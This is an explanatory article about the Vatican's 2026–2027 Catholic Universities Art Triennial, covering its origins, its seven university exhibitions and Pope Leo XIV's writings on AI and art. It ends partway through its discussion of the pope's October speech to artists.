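# The Vatican's 2026 art triennial and its case for human art over AI

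## What is the Catholic Universities Art Triennial, and who is behind it?

The Catholic Universities Art Triennial, or ArtCut, is a series of contemporary art exhibitions at seven Catholic universities in South America, North America, Europe and Africa. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, commissioned it through its Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Vatican ministry for the Church's work in education and the arts. The first edition runs through 2026 and 2027 under the English title "Exercises in Empathy" and is due to close with an exhibition in Venice.

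The organisers tie the series to *Magnifica humanitas*, the first encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) of Pope Leo XIV, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and the Holy See published ten days later. It is about artificial intelligence and the human person, and it bears on art through generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing work. *Vatican Exhibition Series Centers "Fundamentally Human" Art Over AI* (Nayyar, 2026), published in the art magazine Hyperallergic on 28 October 2026, presented the seven shows as a celebration of human creativity in the face of AI's rise. That framing fits the pope's concerns better than it fits the project's history. The project began before the encyclical existed, and its organisers write far more about empathy than about machines.

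### The organisers

The prefect, or head, of the Dicastery is Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça. Pope Francis appointed him in September 2022, after he had run the Vatican library (Harris, 2026, *Sound-based Holy See pavilion opens at Venice Biennale*). The chief curator, Nuno Crespo, credits the cardinal with the idea. Crespo is an art critic with a doctorate in philosophy who directs the School of Arts at Universidade Católica Portuguesa, the Portuguese host. He has written on Kant, Wittgenstein and Walter Benjamin, and on five of the triennial's artists: Aires Mateus, Daniel Blaufuks, Pedro Costa, Julião Sarmento and Rui Chafes.

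Under Crespo, each university has its own curator or curators and can choose its own angle on the common theme. Tolentino himself invited Boston College, which chose "Accompaniment" because its organisers wanted a distinctively Jesuit trait, as the theologian James Keenan explains in Boston College's *Empathy and accompaniment*.

The calendar below comes from the Dicastery for Culture and Education's August press release, *ARTCUT/ Catholic Universities Triennal*, except for the Boston closing date of 15 November, which comes from the college. The release had Boston running into December.

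| City | University | Opening | Closing | Entries on the artist list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | Pontifícia Universidade Católica do Rio de Janeiro | 27 August 2026 | 15 November | 7 |
| Santiago | Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile | 3 September | 22 November | 20 |
| Bogotá | Pontificia Universidad Javeriana | 9 September | November | 13 |
| Boston | Boston College | 23 September | 15 November | 9 |
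| Milan | Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore | 6 October | December | 4 |
| Lisbon | Universidade Católica Portuguesa | 12 October | 15 December | 30 |
| Luanda | Universidade Católica de Angola | 29 October | 20 December | 21 |

On that schedule the four American shows had closed by early December 2026, with Milan, Lisbon and Luanda still to finish.

### How AI entered the account

Crespo's appointment became public on 30 October 2025, at a Vatican congress on education in Rome. In Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Nuno Crespo appointed Chief Curator of the first Art Triennale* (2025), he described the project as a long conversation across many places, in which art, education and culture would meet and show their part in developing "intelligent, humane, and empathetic societies". The university promised emerging and established artists, with work shown in exhibition venues, on digital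 platforms and in urban installations. Its announcement presents empathy as one social good among several, and does not mention AI or the title "Exercises in Empathy".

Crespo was also involved in events about technology around this time. Five days after the announcement, his school held a public conversation between him and several guests on artistic creation and new technical demands, advertised in Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Conversations about "Black Boxes"* (2025). One of the guests, the artist Igor Jesus, is now on the Rio list. From February to May 2026, the school ran a season on art and technology that Crespo helped to curate. These were the school's own events, though, and the 2025 account of the triennial shows no visible influence from them.

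The plan came up again in early May 2026 at the Venice Biennale, a large international art exhibition where the Holy See has a pavilion. Cristiano Grisogoni, of the Dicastery's contemporary art office, told The Art Newspaper that a new triennial would show works by artists and students at seven Catholic universities, then go to Venice in early 2027. Harris's report, published on 7 May, eight days before Leo signed the encyclical, does not give AI as a motive for the plan. The number of universities and the final show in Venice were evidently settled by then.

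AI first appears in the announcement that the Holy See Press Office's *Other information* (2026) lists under 7 August. In the press release, the Dicastery for Culture and Education quotes paragraph 99 of the encyclical, which describes systems that can simulate empathy without understanding what they produce. The dicastery says the triennial is meant to deepen the debate on safeguarding "what is fundamentally human". Tolentino goes further in his accompanying statement, the Holy See Press Office's *L'empatia è una risorsa che le università cattoliche portano in sé*, saying that the triennial springs ("scaturisce") from the pope's appeal.

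The dates rule that out, because Crespo had held his post for more than six months when Leo signed the encyclical. Officials in a Vatican ministry may have known what the pope was drafting, but no published record shows it. The encyclical more likely gave a project already under way its argument, and possibly its name. Smithsonian magazine's *Following Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical, the Vatican Announces a New Art Triennial* calls the triennial's title a direct reference to the letter. The dates allow this, but neither the release nor the cardinal's statement confirms it.

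The first show opened in Rio on 27 August. On 2 October Leo met some thirty artists and curators from the Dicastery's projects, a meeting Giuliano describes in *Does the Church Need Artists?*. Hyperallergic published its report on 28 October, the day before the seventh and last show opened in Luanda.

### What the organisers want from it

Tolentino's statement gives the fullest account of the triennial's purpose, and most of it is about the meaning of empathy. He recalls that the word dates from the late nineteenth century and was first used in aesthetics. The German philosopher Theodor Lipps held that a person looking at an art object projects inner life into it and so feels "inside" it. The same projection was then thought to explain how people read each other's faces. Tolentino takes up the later objection that if everything I recognise in your face is a projection of my own experience,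 I never get beyond myself. Edith Stein, the philosopher and saint who wrote her doctoral dissertation on the problem, answered that we experience another person's pain as belonging to them, but never as they experience it themselves. For Tolentino, this restraint makes empathy a form of knowledge rather than a way of absorbing other people into oneself.

Tolentino then turns to art. He argues that a work is a physical thing (canvas, stone, video, sound) but also carries an intention and an inner life that exceed the material. Viewers have to withhold judgement and keep looking before they classify the work or put it to use. He thinks relationships between people require the same capacity, which is why he describes the triennial as a school of empathy. He contrasts this with AI, which can reproduce the outward signs of compassion but cannot suffer with anyone. When people hand over even emotional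 processes to algorithms, he writes, reaffirming human empathy is an act of cultural conscience and of hope.

This case for human art works only if a work of art carries somebody's inner life in a way that machine output does not, and if practice in looking at art makes people better at understanding one another. Tolentino asserts both without offering evidence, which is normal for an exhibition statement but leaves the case unproved.

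He also wants Catholic universities to form a network with a recognisable common identity, in which each keeps its own language and history. This aim has little to do with AI. The Dicastery for Culture and Education's Spanish release, *ARTCUT / Trienal de las Universidades Católicas*, explains the ministry's interest in similar terms. It says the project lets the ministry present culture and education as one thing, with universities as laboratories for ideas about the common good and social justice.

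Crespo's language is more political. In the curatorial statement, which Boston College quotes at length, he calls the triennial a "moral laboratory" and the works "empathic devices" that visitors need to activate. He warns of a growing dehumanisation and, in answer to the pope's appeal, offers art as a way "to remain human". On 8 October he gave a radio interview that appeared as Observador's *Nuno Crespo* (2026), under a title about exercising our humanity amid a "dictatorship of the algorithm". He said there that artists can shed light on difficult conversations at a time when all conversations seem impossible. "Algorithm" here could as easily mean the ranking systems that decide what people see on social media as image generators. His complaint seems to be that people can no longer talk to each other, and generative AI is at most part of the reason.

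### No rule against AI art

The release, the cardinal's statement and the 2025 announcement contain no rule against using AI and no request that artists declare it. The curators may have applied a private standard, but they haven't published one. A ban would also be surprising because Tolentino has praised an exhibition of art made partly with AI. In November 2024, he tried on a virtual-reality headset at the show of Taiwanese art, held at Taiwan's embassy to the Holy See, and called it "intriguing and extremely innovative", ACI Africa reported.

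Only the English text has the phrase that suggests otherwise, "fundamentally human". The Dicastery for Culture and Education's Italian version, *ARTCUT/ Triennale delle Università Cattoliche*, has "salvaguardia dell'umano" (the safeguarding of the human), and the Spanish is equivalent. The Portuguese version, *ARTCUT / Trienal das Universidades Católicas*, refers to safeguarding the human dimension. In all four languages, the words describe what a public debate should protect, not a kind of art. Hyperallergic's headline applied the adjective to the art instead of the debate and added "over AI". According to the line beneath it, the pope asserts that AI models lack a perspective "necessary to create art", but the sentence from paragraph 99, which Nayyar quotes correctly further down, is about the perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

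Other outlets differed in how much they emphasized AI. Smithsonian magazine had already presented the triennial in August as a celebration of human creativity "in the Age of A.I." Diario de Cultura's *El papa León XIV impulsa una trienal artística* (2026), an Argentine reprint of a story from the news site Infobae, went furthest, describing the pope himself as driving the project to defend human creativity. The Catholic press mostly gave AI less attention. The Vatican's own news service, in a story that ran in Washington as El Pregonero's *Trienal de Arte de las Universidades Católicas* (2026), chose a headline about dialogue between aesthetics and ethics. Centore's *Catholic Universities Art Triennial exhibit brings imaginative empathy to Boston*, in the National Catholic Reporter, mentions empathy but not AI in its headline. *La rivoluzione dell'empatia all'Università Cattolica*, in the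 Italian weekly Famiglia Cristiana, is an exception, with a summary that lists AI among the artists' subjects.

### The figures

Published figures for the triennial differ, mostly because people count different things. Crespo counts 104 artists, 14 curators, 8 cities and 3 continents in a statement on Boston College's *Art Cut* page. The Dicastery for Culture and Education counts around 100 artists, 15 curators, 7 cities and 4 continents in the Spanish release.

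The eighth city must be Venice. There are four continents rather than three if North and South America are counted separately. Tolentino's statement thanks fourteen local curators by name, so the fifteenth is Crespo, who presumably left himself out of his own total. The city lists in the press release have 104 entries but only 102 different names, because Deborah Stratman appears in both Santiago and Luanda, and the duo Bárbara Wagner and Benjamin de Burca in both Boston and Luanda. Several of these names are duos or collectives, so the number of people is higher, and "more than 100 artists" is the safest description.

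### Money and the Venice finale

No budget for the triennial appears to be public, and it is unknown how Rome and the universities divide the costs. The press release lists no sponsor, although the bank Intesa Sanpaolo sponsored the Vatican's pavilion at the 2026 Biennale, according to Barone's *The Vatican brings Hildegard of Bingen to the Biennale*. Universidade Católica Portuguesa promotes the Lisbon show on its donations site, in *The Art of Shaping the Future*, so the hosts may raise some of the money themselves.

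Crespo is to curate an exhibition in Venice of works selected from each of the seven venues. The organisers have not announced a building or an opening date, and the year is not settled. In May, Grisogoni spoke of early 2027. According to the August release, the series will end in Venice within 2026–2027, while Boston College puts the exhibition in 2028.

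## What do the seven exhibitions show?

The Venice exhibition will draw on seven shows that differ widely in size, subject and setting. Milan's had four artists and Boston's occupied one library room, while Lisbon's has thirty entries on its artist list and is spread over three sites. As of 6 December 2026, only the Lisbon and Luanda shows are still scheduled to be open. Lisbon's runs until 15 December and, according to the August schedule, Luanda's runs until 20 December. Milan's closed on 20 November, earlier than the date given in that schedule.

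Public detail about the exhibitions is just as uneven. Boston College has described every artist in its show. For Santiago, Bogotá and Luanda, the Dicastery for Culture and Education published names and dates in August but no subtitles, local curators or titles of works. Those three cities account for 54 of the 104 entries on the list, so any judgement about what the triennial shows has to be based on less than half of the entries.

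### Rio de Janeiro

The first show, subtitled "Respiração" (Breath), ran from 27 August to 15 November at the Solar Grandjean de Montigny, a university museum in the former house of a nineteenth-century French architect. Admission was free. Luiz Camillo Osorio and Carlos Eduardo Félix da Costa curated it with Crespo in three parts called "Sigh", "Breathe" and "Conspire", according to Artdaily's *João Modé opens new site-specific exhibition at PUC-Rio's Solar Grandjean de Montigny* (2026). The Portuguese verbs *suspirar*, *respirar* and *conspirar* share a Latin root, and "conspire" originally meant "breathe together", which is probably how the curators connected breath with empathy.

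The best-known of the seven artists are Arthur Jafa, an American who edits found footage of Black life into film montages, and Anna Maria Maiolino, an Italian-born Brazilian who received the Venice Biennale's lifetime award in 2024. Brígida Baltar, who died in 2022, collected mist and dew in glass vessels. Those pieces would suit a show about breath, but the Dicastery did not list the works.

João Modé made "CHÃO e|and CHAOS + AQUI" for the basement of the house. The title plays on the Portuguese word for floor. He covered part of the floor with clay, a common building material, and worked with the basement's arches, small rooms, ceiling height and damp. He also brought in objects suggested by research into the history of the house, including a bamboo arbour.

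In the same space Modé projected "AQUI" (Here), a film he has been working on since 2009, which gathers photographs of his journeys since the late 1980s. No people appear in it, though voices can sometimes be heard. He wants to question how photography forms memories of places and times.

This work is an odd choice for an exhibition about empathy, since there is nobody on the screen to feel for. Visitors stand in a damp cellar and look at places that somebody else thought worth recording. This is close to the patient looking that Tolentino asks of viewers, but it has no obvious connection with machines.

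### Santiago and Bogotá

The Santiago show opened at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile on 3 September and was due to close on 22 November. Several of its twenty entries are by artists who work with land, plants or the indigenous traditions of the Americas. Hamish Fulton, from Britain, takes long walks and exhibits only photographs and text that record them. Antonio Pichillá and Benvenuto Chavajay are Maya artists from Guatemala. Bernardo Oyarzún filled Chile's pavilion at the 2017 Venice Biennale with more than a thousand Mapuche masks.

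Two other artists have dealt with technology before. Korakrit Arunanondchai, from Thailand, makes videos in which drones and ghosts appear alongside his family, and the Chilean artist Patricia Domínguez combines plant healing with digital imagery. If the Santiago show had a work about machines, one of these two is the most likely to have made it.

The Bogotá exhibition opened next, on 9 September, at the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana and was due to close in November. Its best-known artist is Apichatpong Weerasethakul, the Thai director who won the Palme d'Or at Cannes in 2010. His later film *Memoria* (2021), shot in Colombia, is about a woman who hears a noise that nobody else can hear. The exhibition also included Claudia Andujar, who spent decades photographing the Yanomami people of the Brazilian Amazon and campaigning for their right to their land. Both careers suit an exhibition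 on empathy, but we can't infer from them which works were shown in Bogotá.

### Boston

The Boston show ran from 23 September to 15 November in a room with stained-glass windows in Boston College's Burns Library. Sheila Gallagher, an artist who teaches at the college, co-curated it. The organisers use the subtitle, "Accompaniment", to mean staying beside a person who is suffering or overlooked. Gallagher describes the artists' work as a form of "keeping company", and she hoped visitors would get past an intellectual response and feel close to the people in the works.

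In discussing the theme, the theologian James Keenan cites Pope Leo on a world in conflict rather than on AI. Boston College's long article presenting the show does not mention AI.

"Final Meals", by the Chicago group Lucky Pierre, is the hardest of the works to watch. The Texas prison authorities published the last meals requested by people executed in the state since 1982. Since the early 2000s, the group has been recreating these meals with volunteers and filming people as they eat them. The video now lasts 122 hours, and the library showed eight of them on a loop, according to Boston College's *Exercises in Empathy*. Few visitors can have seen more than a handful of meals. They saw someone eating food that another person had chosen as a last meal, and had to imagine the person who chose it. The group planned to cook a meal with volunteers on 27 October for people at the college who work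 in prison ministry and prison justice.

Deb Todd Wheeler's "Book of Walks" (2024) is gentler and more private. Wheeler, a Boston artist, has devised about 300 "grief walks", in which one mourner and one companion listen to music and sounds linked to particular places. Her book describes some of the walks, and readers can hear the audio by scanning a printed code with a phone. On All Souls' Day, 2 November, she was to lead a sung meditation in the labyrinth outside the library. "Book of Walks" depended on digital technology more than any other work in the room, and its purpose was to help two people mourn together.

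Of the seven exhibitions, Lisa Elmaleh's photographs deal most directly with current events. She travelled along the border between the United States and Mexico with a large-format camera while volunteering with aid organisations. The show included nine pictures from the resulting series, "Promised Land/Tierra Prometida". One, from 2022, is a black-and-white portrait of four nuns in Nogales, on the Mexican side. Elmaleh photographs asylum seekers as well as the people who feed, shelter and treat them. A large-format camera is slow and needs the sitter's cooperation, so she has to spend some time with the people she photographs.

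Much of the rest was cloth, wood and basketry. Artdaily's *Boston College selected to present "Exercises in Empathy" global exhibition* (2026) reports that Sidival Fila, a Brazilian-born Franciscan friar who lives in a convent in Rome, sent seven new works and Sónia Gomes eleven. Fila stitches and stretches old linen, silk and brocade. One of his sculptures is a wooden beam construction more than two metres tall and twelve centimetres wide, with glued textiles and hand-painted thread. Gomes, who works in São Paulo, knots and twists worn clothes and other used fabric into abstract forms. Jeremy Frey, a basket maker of the Passamaquoddy people of Maine, gathers his own ash wood and sweetgrass and weaves them with inherited techniques. The three artists' materials were once old cloth, worn clothes or living plants, and a visitor can see how much handling went into the finished works.

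The remaining entries were films. "Mary's Day", a twelve-minute documentary by Baylis Glascock, records a procession that the nun and Pop artist Corita Kent helped make famous at her Los Angeles college in 1964. Manthia Diawara's 2009 film follows the philosopher Édouard Glissant across the Atlantic as he talks about how cultures mix. In "RISE" (2018), Bárbara Wagner and Benjamin de Burca combine documentary with musical performance to explore migration and identity. The duo devise the script, costumes and soundtrack with the people they film.

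### Milan

The Milan show opened on 6 October at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore. Its subtitle, "Spiritual Machines", suggests art about AI. Crespo curated it with Elena Di Raddo and Alessandra Squizzato. Zazoom's *Art Cut alla Cattolica di Milano la mostra Esercizi di empatia* (2026), a summary of a Vatican News report, lists four artists: Gian Maria Tosatti, Rui Chafes, Orla Barry and Rodrigo Cass. Chafes is a Portuguese sculptor who works mostly in blackened steel. Tosatti, who represented Italy at the 2022 Venice Biennale, builds installations that fill whole buildings. The university put the works in its courtyards, classrooms and interiors, according to Zazoom's *Art Cut ’26 trova spazio alla Cattolica di Milano* (2026).

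"Respiro" (Breath) occupied an upstairs corridor overlooking a Renaissance courtyard. Gioia Locati describes it in il Giornale's *In Cattolica l'empatia che accende le macchine* (2026) without naming the artist. In low light, liquid dripped from a ceiling grate and formed a bloodstain below. The corridor stayed open, and students and lecturers kept walking through it. Locati repeats a description of the work as something that crosses the building under its skin. The work was a fair and uncomfortable test of attention to others. Most exhibitions rely on people choosing to visit, but here students on their way to a lecture had to decide whether to stop for what looked like blood.

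The work contains no obvious machine apart from the plumbing. It makes the building look like a body, and the encyclical says AI systems lack bodies. The "machines" in the subtitle could be AI systems or the works of art themselves, understood as devices that produce an inner experience.

Some evidence supports the first reading. The subtitle echoes Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that computers would one day claim to have spiritual experiences, though the curators may not have had the book in mind. Press reports on the opening quoted the pope's remark about simulated empathy, and Famiglia Cristiana's summary lists AI among the artists' subjects.

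The second reading fits the known works better. Crespo's phrase "empathic devices" supports it, as does Locati's headline about empathy switching the machines on. At the opening, Tolentino spoke of art giving people back a space for their inner life. Zazoom's *Arte tecnologia e sacro in mostra* (2026) reproduces part of a report from the newspaper Il Giorno, which counted fourteen works and described them as joining matter and the form of space to a need for transcendence. A short summary above the excerpt describes the installations as combining artistic and technological elements, but the excerpt gives no example.

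Only one of the fourteen works is described in any detail, so the question remains partly open. Squizzato discussed the show for twenty minutes on a Milan radio programme, which its host posted on Spreaker as *Arte tra empatia e macchine, la sfida dell'Università Cattolica*. The episode's blurb describes empathy as the ability to relate to others and see the world from different perspectives. It mentions machines only in the episode's title and the show's subtitle.

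### Lisbon

Crespo's university hosts the largest show, which opened on 12 October at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, the Museu do Chiado (a national museum of contemporary art) and Brotéria (a Jesuit cultural centre). *Vaticano apresenta Trienal em Lisboa para relançar a empatia através da arte* (2026), a report by the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP, lists the venues but gives no local subtitle or curator.

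The Lisbon exhibition also has the most famous artists. Mona Hatoum, a Palestinian artist born in Beirut and based in London, enlarges or electrifies household objects until they become threatening. Martha Rosler, an American, pasted news photographs of the Vietnam War into magazine pictures of comfortable living rooms. William Eggleston's photographs of everyday things in the American South did much to get colour photography into art museums. The Dicastery did not name any of their works in the exhibition.

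Houses recur so often in the listed artists' work that it is unlikely to be chance. Gordon Matta-Clark sawed a suburban American house in two in 1974. Heidi Bucher coated room walls in latex and peeled off the skins. Aires Mateus is an architecture practice, and Carlos Bunga builds fragile rooms out of cardboard.

The titles in the captions of Nayyar's report, along with the artists' earlier careers, suggest that the exhibition is about shelter and what it is like to be without it. One photograph taken at the university shows Bunga's "Nómada. Aprendendo a fazer o pino" ("Nomad. Learning to do a handstand", 2025) in front, Andreia Santana's "Walk Through Frame" (2024) in the middle and Julião Sarmento's "Perfect Home" (2019) at the back. Shelter would be a sensible way to approach empathy in a city with many migrants.

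Nayyar's report opens with a photograph of another Lisbon work, Vanderlei Lopes's "Coração" (Heart). Lopes made it in 2013, nine years before image generators came into wide public use.

### Luanda

The last show was due to open on 29 October at the Universidade Católica de Angola, and many of its artists are Angolan. Edson Chagas is the best known internationally, because his photographs filled the Angolan pavilion that won the top national prize at the 2013 Venice Biennale. Sammy Baloji, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, combines colonial archive pictures with images of the ruins of the mining industry the colonisers built. Kiluanji Kia Henda once documented an invented Angolan mission to the sun, using photographs of Luanda's monuments and buildings to represent the space programme.

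The Dicastery did not say whether the American filmmaker Deborah Stratman and the duo Wagner and de Burca are showing the same works here as in their other cities.

The "de-humanisation" that Crespo warns of has meanings in Luanda that predate the debate about software. The city was one of the main ports of the Atlantic slave trade, Portuguese rule lasted until 1975, and the civil war that followed ended only in 2002. Several of the artists have based much of their work on that history. A list of names doesn't show whether they return to it here, but it would be surprising if none did.

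### The works and the "over AI" headline

The exhibitions support the "fundamentally human" part of Nayyar's headline well. Mourning, migration, execution, shelter and the reuse of old cloth are human subjects, and many of the works show the marks of hands. The "over AI" part has less support. None of the works described by the hosts, Artdaily, il Giornale or Nayyar is about AI, and only one of the three known subtitles, "Spiritual Machines", refers to machines.

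Those descriptions identify works by about fifteen of the 104 entries, nine of them in Boston. An unreported video in Santiago or sculpture in Milan could well be about AI. But the Vatican put the encyclical at the top of its press release, so the hosts would have had strong reason to publicise a major work on AI if the series had one.

The dates also count against reading the series as a response to generative AI. Seventeen works either have a published date or were new for the triennial. Artists began or finished seven of them before 2022: "Mary's Day", "Final Meals", "AQUI", Diawara's film, "Coração", "RISE" and "Perfect Home". The makers of the other ten could have had AI in mind, but these works include Fila's textiles, Frey's basketry and Modé's clay floor, whose methods would have been familiar long before computers.

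Some of the artists died too early to have responded to it. The Portuguese modernist painter Amadeo de Souza-Cardoso died in 1918, and Corita Kent died in 1986. The list for Lisbon, the largest show, has thirty entries, and at least seven are artists who died before 2022. Besides Souza-Cardoso, they include Matta-Clark, Bucher, Sarmento, Francesca Woodman, Helena Almeida and Ana Vieira.

Boston had five films or videos and a book with location-based sound, and Modé projected a film in Rio, so the works also don't amount to a stand against technology. None of the descriptions mentions AI, but an artist may still have used it. The organisers published no request to declare it, and ordinary software for editing pictures, film and sound now includes AI features. An artist could have used one to clean up a soundtrack and seen no reason to mention it.

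An exhibition can argue against AI without depicting it, so the headline could be defended on those grounds. Nayyar reads the series as placing empathy and self-reflection ahead of technological progress, and a hand-stitched beam or a 122-hour record of people eating does contrast with an image generated in seconds. But visitors have to think of the AI image themselves. Curators could have mounted much the same exhibitions in 2015 with a different introductory text. The encyclical quoted in the publicity is the main link between these works and AI.

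The shows can contribute only so much to the Vatican's case. They offer good examples of art that comes out of somebody's life, such as a friar's sewing and a mourner's walk. But they do not appear to put machine-made work beside human work, so visitors cannot find out whether they can see or feel the difference.

### Reviews and visitor numbers

Most of the coverage announces the shows without assessing them. Artdaily's piece on Boston follows the college's own text almost word for word. il Giornale gave Milan one paragraph, and RTP's written report on Lisbon consists mainly of the encyclical quotation and the venues. None of these is a critic's review, and none gives an attendance figure. An ordinary count would have been difficult in Milan because people who were only using the corridor also passed under "Respiro".

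## What has Pope Leo XIV said about AI and art?

The exhibitions contain so little about machines that the case against machine-made art has to come from the pope's own words. Leo addressed the subject in four main texts between November 2025 and October 2026, and his claims grew stronger over time. He first observed that algorithms repeat what has already succeeded. By the end, he was saying that what a machine generates is a different kind of thing from art, regardless of how it looks. The encyclical, which the triennial's organisers quote, came in between and does not go that far.

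### Before the encyclical

On 15 November 2025, Leo XIV received people from the film industry at the Vatican. In *Encounter with the World of Cinema* (2025), he praised film as a popular art and worried that cinemas were disappearing from towns. He mentioned algorithms in only one sentence, saying that their logic "tends to repeat what 'works,'" whereas art "opens up what is possible". He then asked film-makers to defend slowness, silence and difference.

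Leo did not mention AI. His speech was about vanishing cinemas and screens that are always on, so he was most likely criticizing the software that streaming services and social networks use to choose what people see next. The sentence also fits image generators, which learn from past work, but Leo was not yet asking whether a machine could make a film.

In the same address, Leo told his audience that art must engage with "the mystery of frailty", an idea that returns in his later encyclical. He also thanked seventeen trades by name, from electricians to special effects technicians, and said that a film depends on hundreds of people. So he accepts that art can be the work of many people using machinery.

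In January 2026, Leo XIV addressed AI directly in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the World Day of Social Communications, the Church's annual day on the media. He wrote that AI systems have increasingly taken control of the production of texts, music and videos. He warned that much of the human creative industry risks "being dismantled and replaced with the label 'Powered by AI'". The public would become "passive consumers of unthought thoughts", while masterpieces of music, art and literature serve as "mere training grounds for machines". Publications outside the religious press also quoted the passage, including the computer games magazine PC Gamer.

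These are mostly complaints about consequences. Artists may lose their work, audiences may get things that nobody thought about or cared for, and companies use the great works of the past as raw material. Leo gave no figures for these. Only the phrase "unthought thoughts" describes AI output itself, and he did not develop it. He wrote that the real question is what people can achieve, whatever machines may be able to do, and that people who surrender their imagination to machines would be burying their talents. This alludes to the parable of the servant who hides his master's money in the ground instead of putting it to use.

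Leo also made his most practical proposals in the January message. He said that media companies should clearly mark content that AI has generated or altered, and that society must protect the authorship and ownership of work by journalists and "other content creators". He described the task as guiding digital innovation, not stopping it, and hoped for an "alliance" in which people make these tools their allies. He used the same word in October, this time with artists as the allies.

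### What AI is, according to the encyclical

Art is a small part of *Magnifica humanitas*, which has 43,000 words (Harris, 2026, *A modern Tower of Babel?*) in five chapters and 245 numbered points (LaPresse, 2026). Much of it concerns power, truth, work and war.

Before describing AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV acknowledges in paragraph 98 that any statement about it may soon be out of date because the systems develop so quickly. He also acknowledges that nobody, including their designers, understands well how they work. He calls them more "cultivated" than "built" because developers set up a framework and the system's abilities grow within it without anyone designing every detail. He adds that the systems' internal representations and computational processes remain unknown for now.

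Leo is much more confident in paragraph 99, which the triennial's press release quotes. He writes that AI systems have no body or moral conscience, undergo no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. In his view, they do not mature through relationships or know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. They can imitate language and simulate empathy, often faster than any human could respond, but they "do not understand what they produce". He says that what engineers call learning is statistical adaptation to data and feedback, without inner growth.

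These two paragraphs are hard to reconcile, because if nobody knows what goes on inside the systems, nobody can have confirmed that they lack experience. Leo starts from what a human life consists of, including choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity, and observes that a model has had no such life, so his grounds are probably not technical. That observation doesn't depend on the details of a neural network, but his claim that a model feels nothing does, so the caution of paragraph 98 ought to apply to it. Researchers have since gathered evidence on both sides of whether models feel anything.

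Leo says AI systems fail to understand because they lack an "affective, relational and spiritual perspective". In this sense, understanding grief means knowing it as a person who has lost someone. A model might explain an elegy better than most readers do and still not understand it. His claim is therefore hard to refute with test scores, and it does not predict that a model will write bad elegies.

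In paragraph 100, Leo calls AI a valuable tool and accepts that quick access to information, analysis and media content makes life easier. He says even AI's imitation of advice or friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful". But he warns that this ease can also encourage people to look for ready-made answers and "weaken personal creativity and judgment". A painter who lets AI decide every composition, for example, might produce excellent canvases but gradually lose the ability to compose.

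In paragraph 111, Leo addresses AI developers more warmly than the headlines might suggest. He writes that technological innovation can, in one sense, "represent human participation in the divine act of creation". He compares developers to artists and writers because both must consider the values their creations convey. The creativity he has in mind is that of people, not software. He doesn't discuss artists who train or direct a model, although their choices shape the images much as a developer's choices shape the model.

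### The "spark" in paragraph 122

The passage on art that Leo later quoted to artists comes at the end of five paragraphs on human limits. Those paragraphs follow a critique of transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. Leo argues that people mature through illness, old age, failure and loss, and that compassion also has a place in these experiences. He says it is right to relieve suffering, but that eliminating it entirely would also extinguish love and desire.

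In paragraph 121 he acknowledges that human weakness also includes evil, but writes that even when people do terrible things, "a small light continues to shine within humanity". He cites Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist and survivor of the Nazi camps, who wrote that man invented the gas chambers and also walked into them upright, with a prayer on his lips.

Leo explains this light in paragraph 122. He writes that because people experience vulnerability, suffering and failure, they can recognise the dignity of every person, sense a fraternity greater than themselves and see injustice as a scandal. "Authentic culture and art preserve this spark," he continues, "resisting the normalization of evil." The spark is therefore a moral sense that people gain by living with limits, rather than talent or originality.

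His examples fit that reading. Beethoven's Ninth Symphony expresses a desire for unity, Picasso's *Guernica* denounces dehumanisation, and *Schindler's List* calls on people not to forget. Leo does not say whether he means the novel or Steven Spielberg's film, though Harris takes it to be the novel. Leo chose all three works for what they express about how people treat each other. That reading would need more explanation to cover a still life or an abstract textile, like several in the Boston show.

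Paragraph 122 does not mention AI. The threat to the spark there is evil that has come to seem normal, which people can bring about without AI. Leo credits "authentic" art with preserving the spark, which implies that some human work does not. In May, then, he was distinguishing art that keeps people's moral sense awake from art that doesn't, rather than comparing human art with AI art.

Leo mentions another spark in paragraph 140, in a passage on education. He borrows it from Plato, who wrote that understanding catches fire after long discussion, as flint sparks when struck. Leo uses the image to argue for patience and restraint in using AI, because quick answers can extinguish the wish to ask questions. This spark is closer to the popular idea of creativity than the one he quoted to the artists.

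### The October speech

Leo returned to the limits of AI on 25 September 2026 at UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. He argued that AI can correlate data but cannot answer the question of what life means (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*). One week later, he applied this contrast to art.

In *To the Artists participating in the Meeting promoted by the Dicastery* (2026), Leo XIV contrasts art with search engines. He says that search engines, however powerful, return what already exists and tend to give people what they already want. He calls art "a different kind of 'search engine'", one that inquires instead of indexing. He made the same point with a different example in his cinema address, and it fits the meeting's title, "The Art of Possibility".

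He then names homogenisation, the tendency of works to become more alike, as a danger alongside censorship. The Italian text, published as *Artisti partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dal Dicastero per la Cultura e l'Educazione* (Leo XIV, 2026), uses "appiattimento", or flattening, which suggests a loss of depth as well as variety. In Italian he also praises art that slows the gaze ("rallenta lo sguardo"), which echoes his plea to film-makers for slowness more clearly than the English "draws our gaze".

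*Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI* (Lee, 2026) describes these as threats "under AI". Leo attributed them to a broader cause, "the age of technology and consumerism", and had not yet mentioned AI at that point in the speech.

When he turns to AI, he says that people urgently need to distinguish human art from what machines produce. The difference is "ontological", he says, "even before an aesthetic one", because a machine generates its images "through statistical calculation based on millions of images created by others". This claim is directly about art and AI, and it is stronger than anything in the earlier texts.

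An ontological difference is a difference in what a thing is. A perfect counterfeit banknote looks like a real one and can be spent like one until someone discovers it, but it is not money, because the central bank did not issue it. Leo is making a similar claim about pictures. If he is right, an experiment in which viewers fail to tell human images from generated ones would have no bearing on his main point. The words "even before" suggest that he expects an aesthetic difference too, but his argument doesn't depend on one.

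Leo first contrasts machine products with "human art", which allows for another kind of art. In the next sentence he contrasts them with "art" alone, which excludes them from art altogether.

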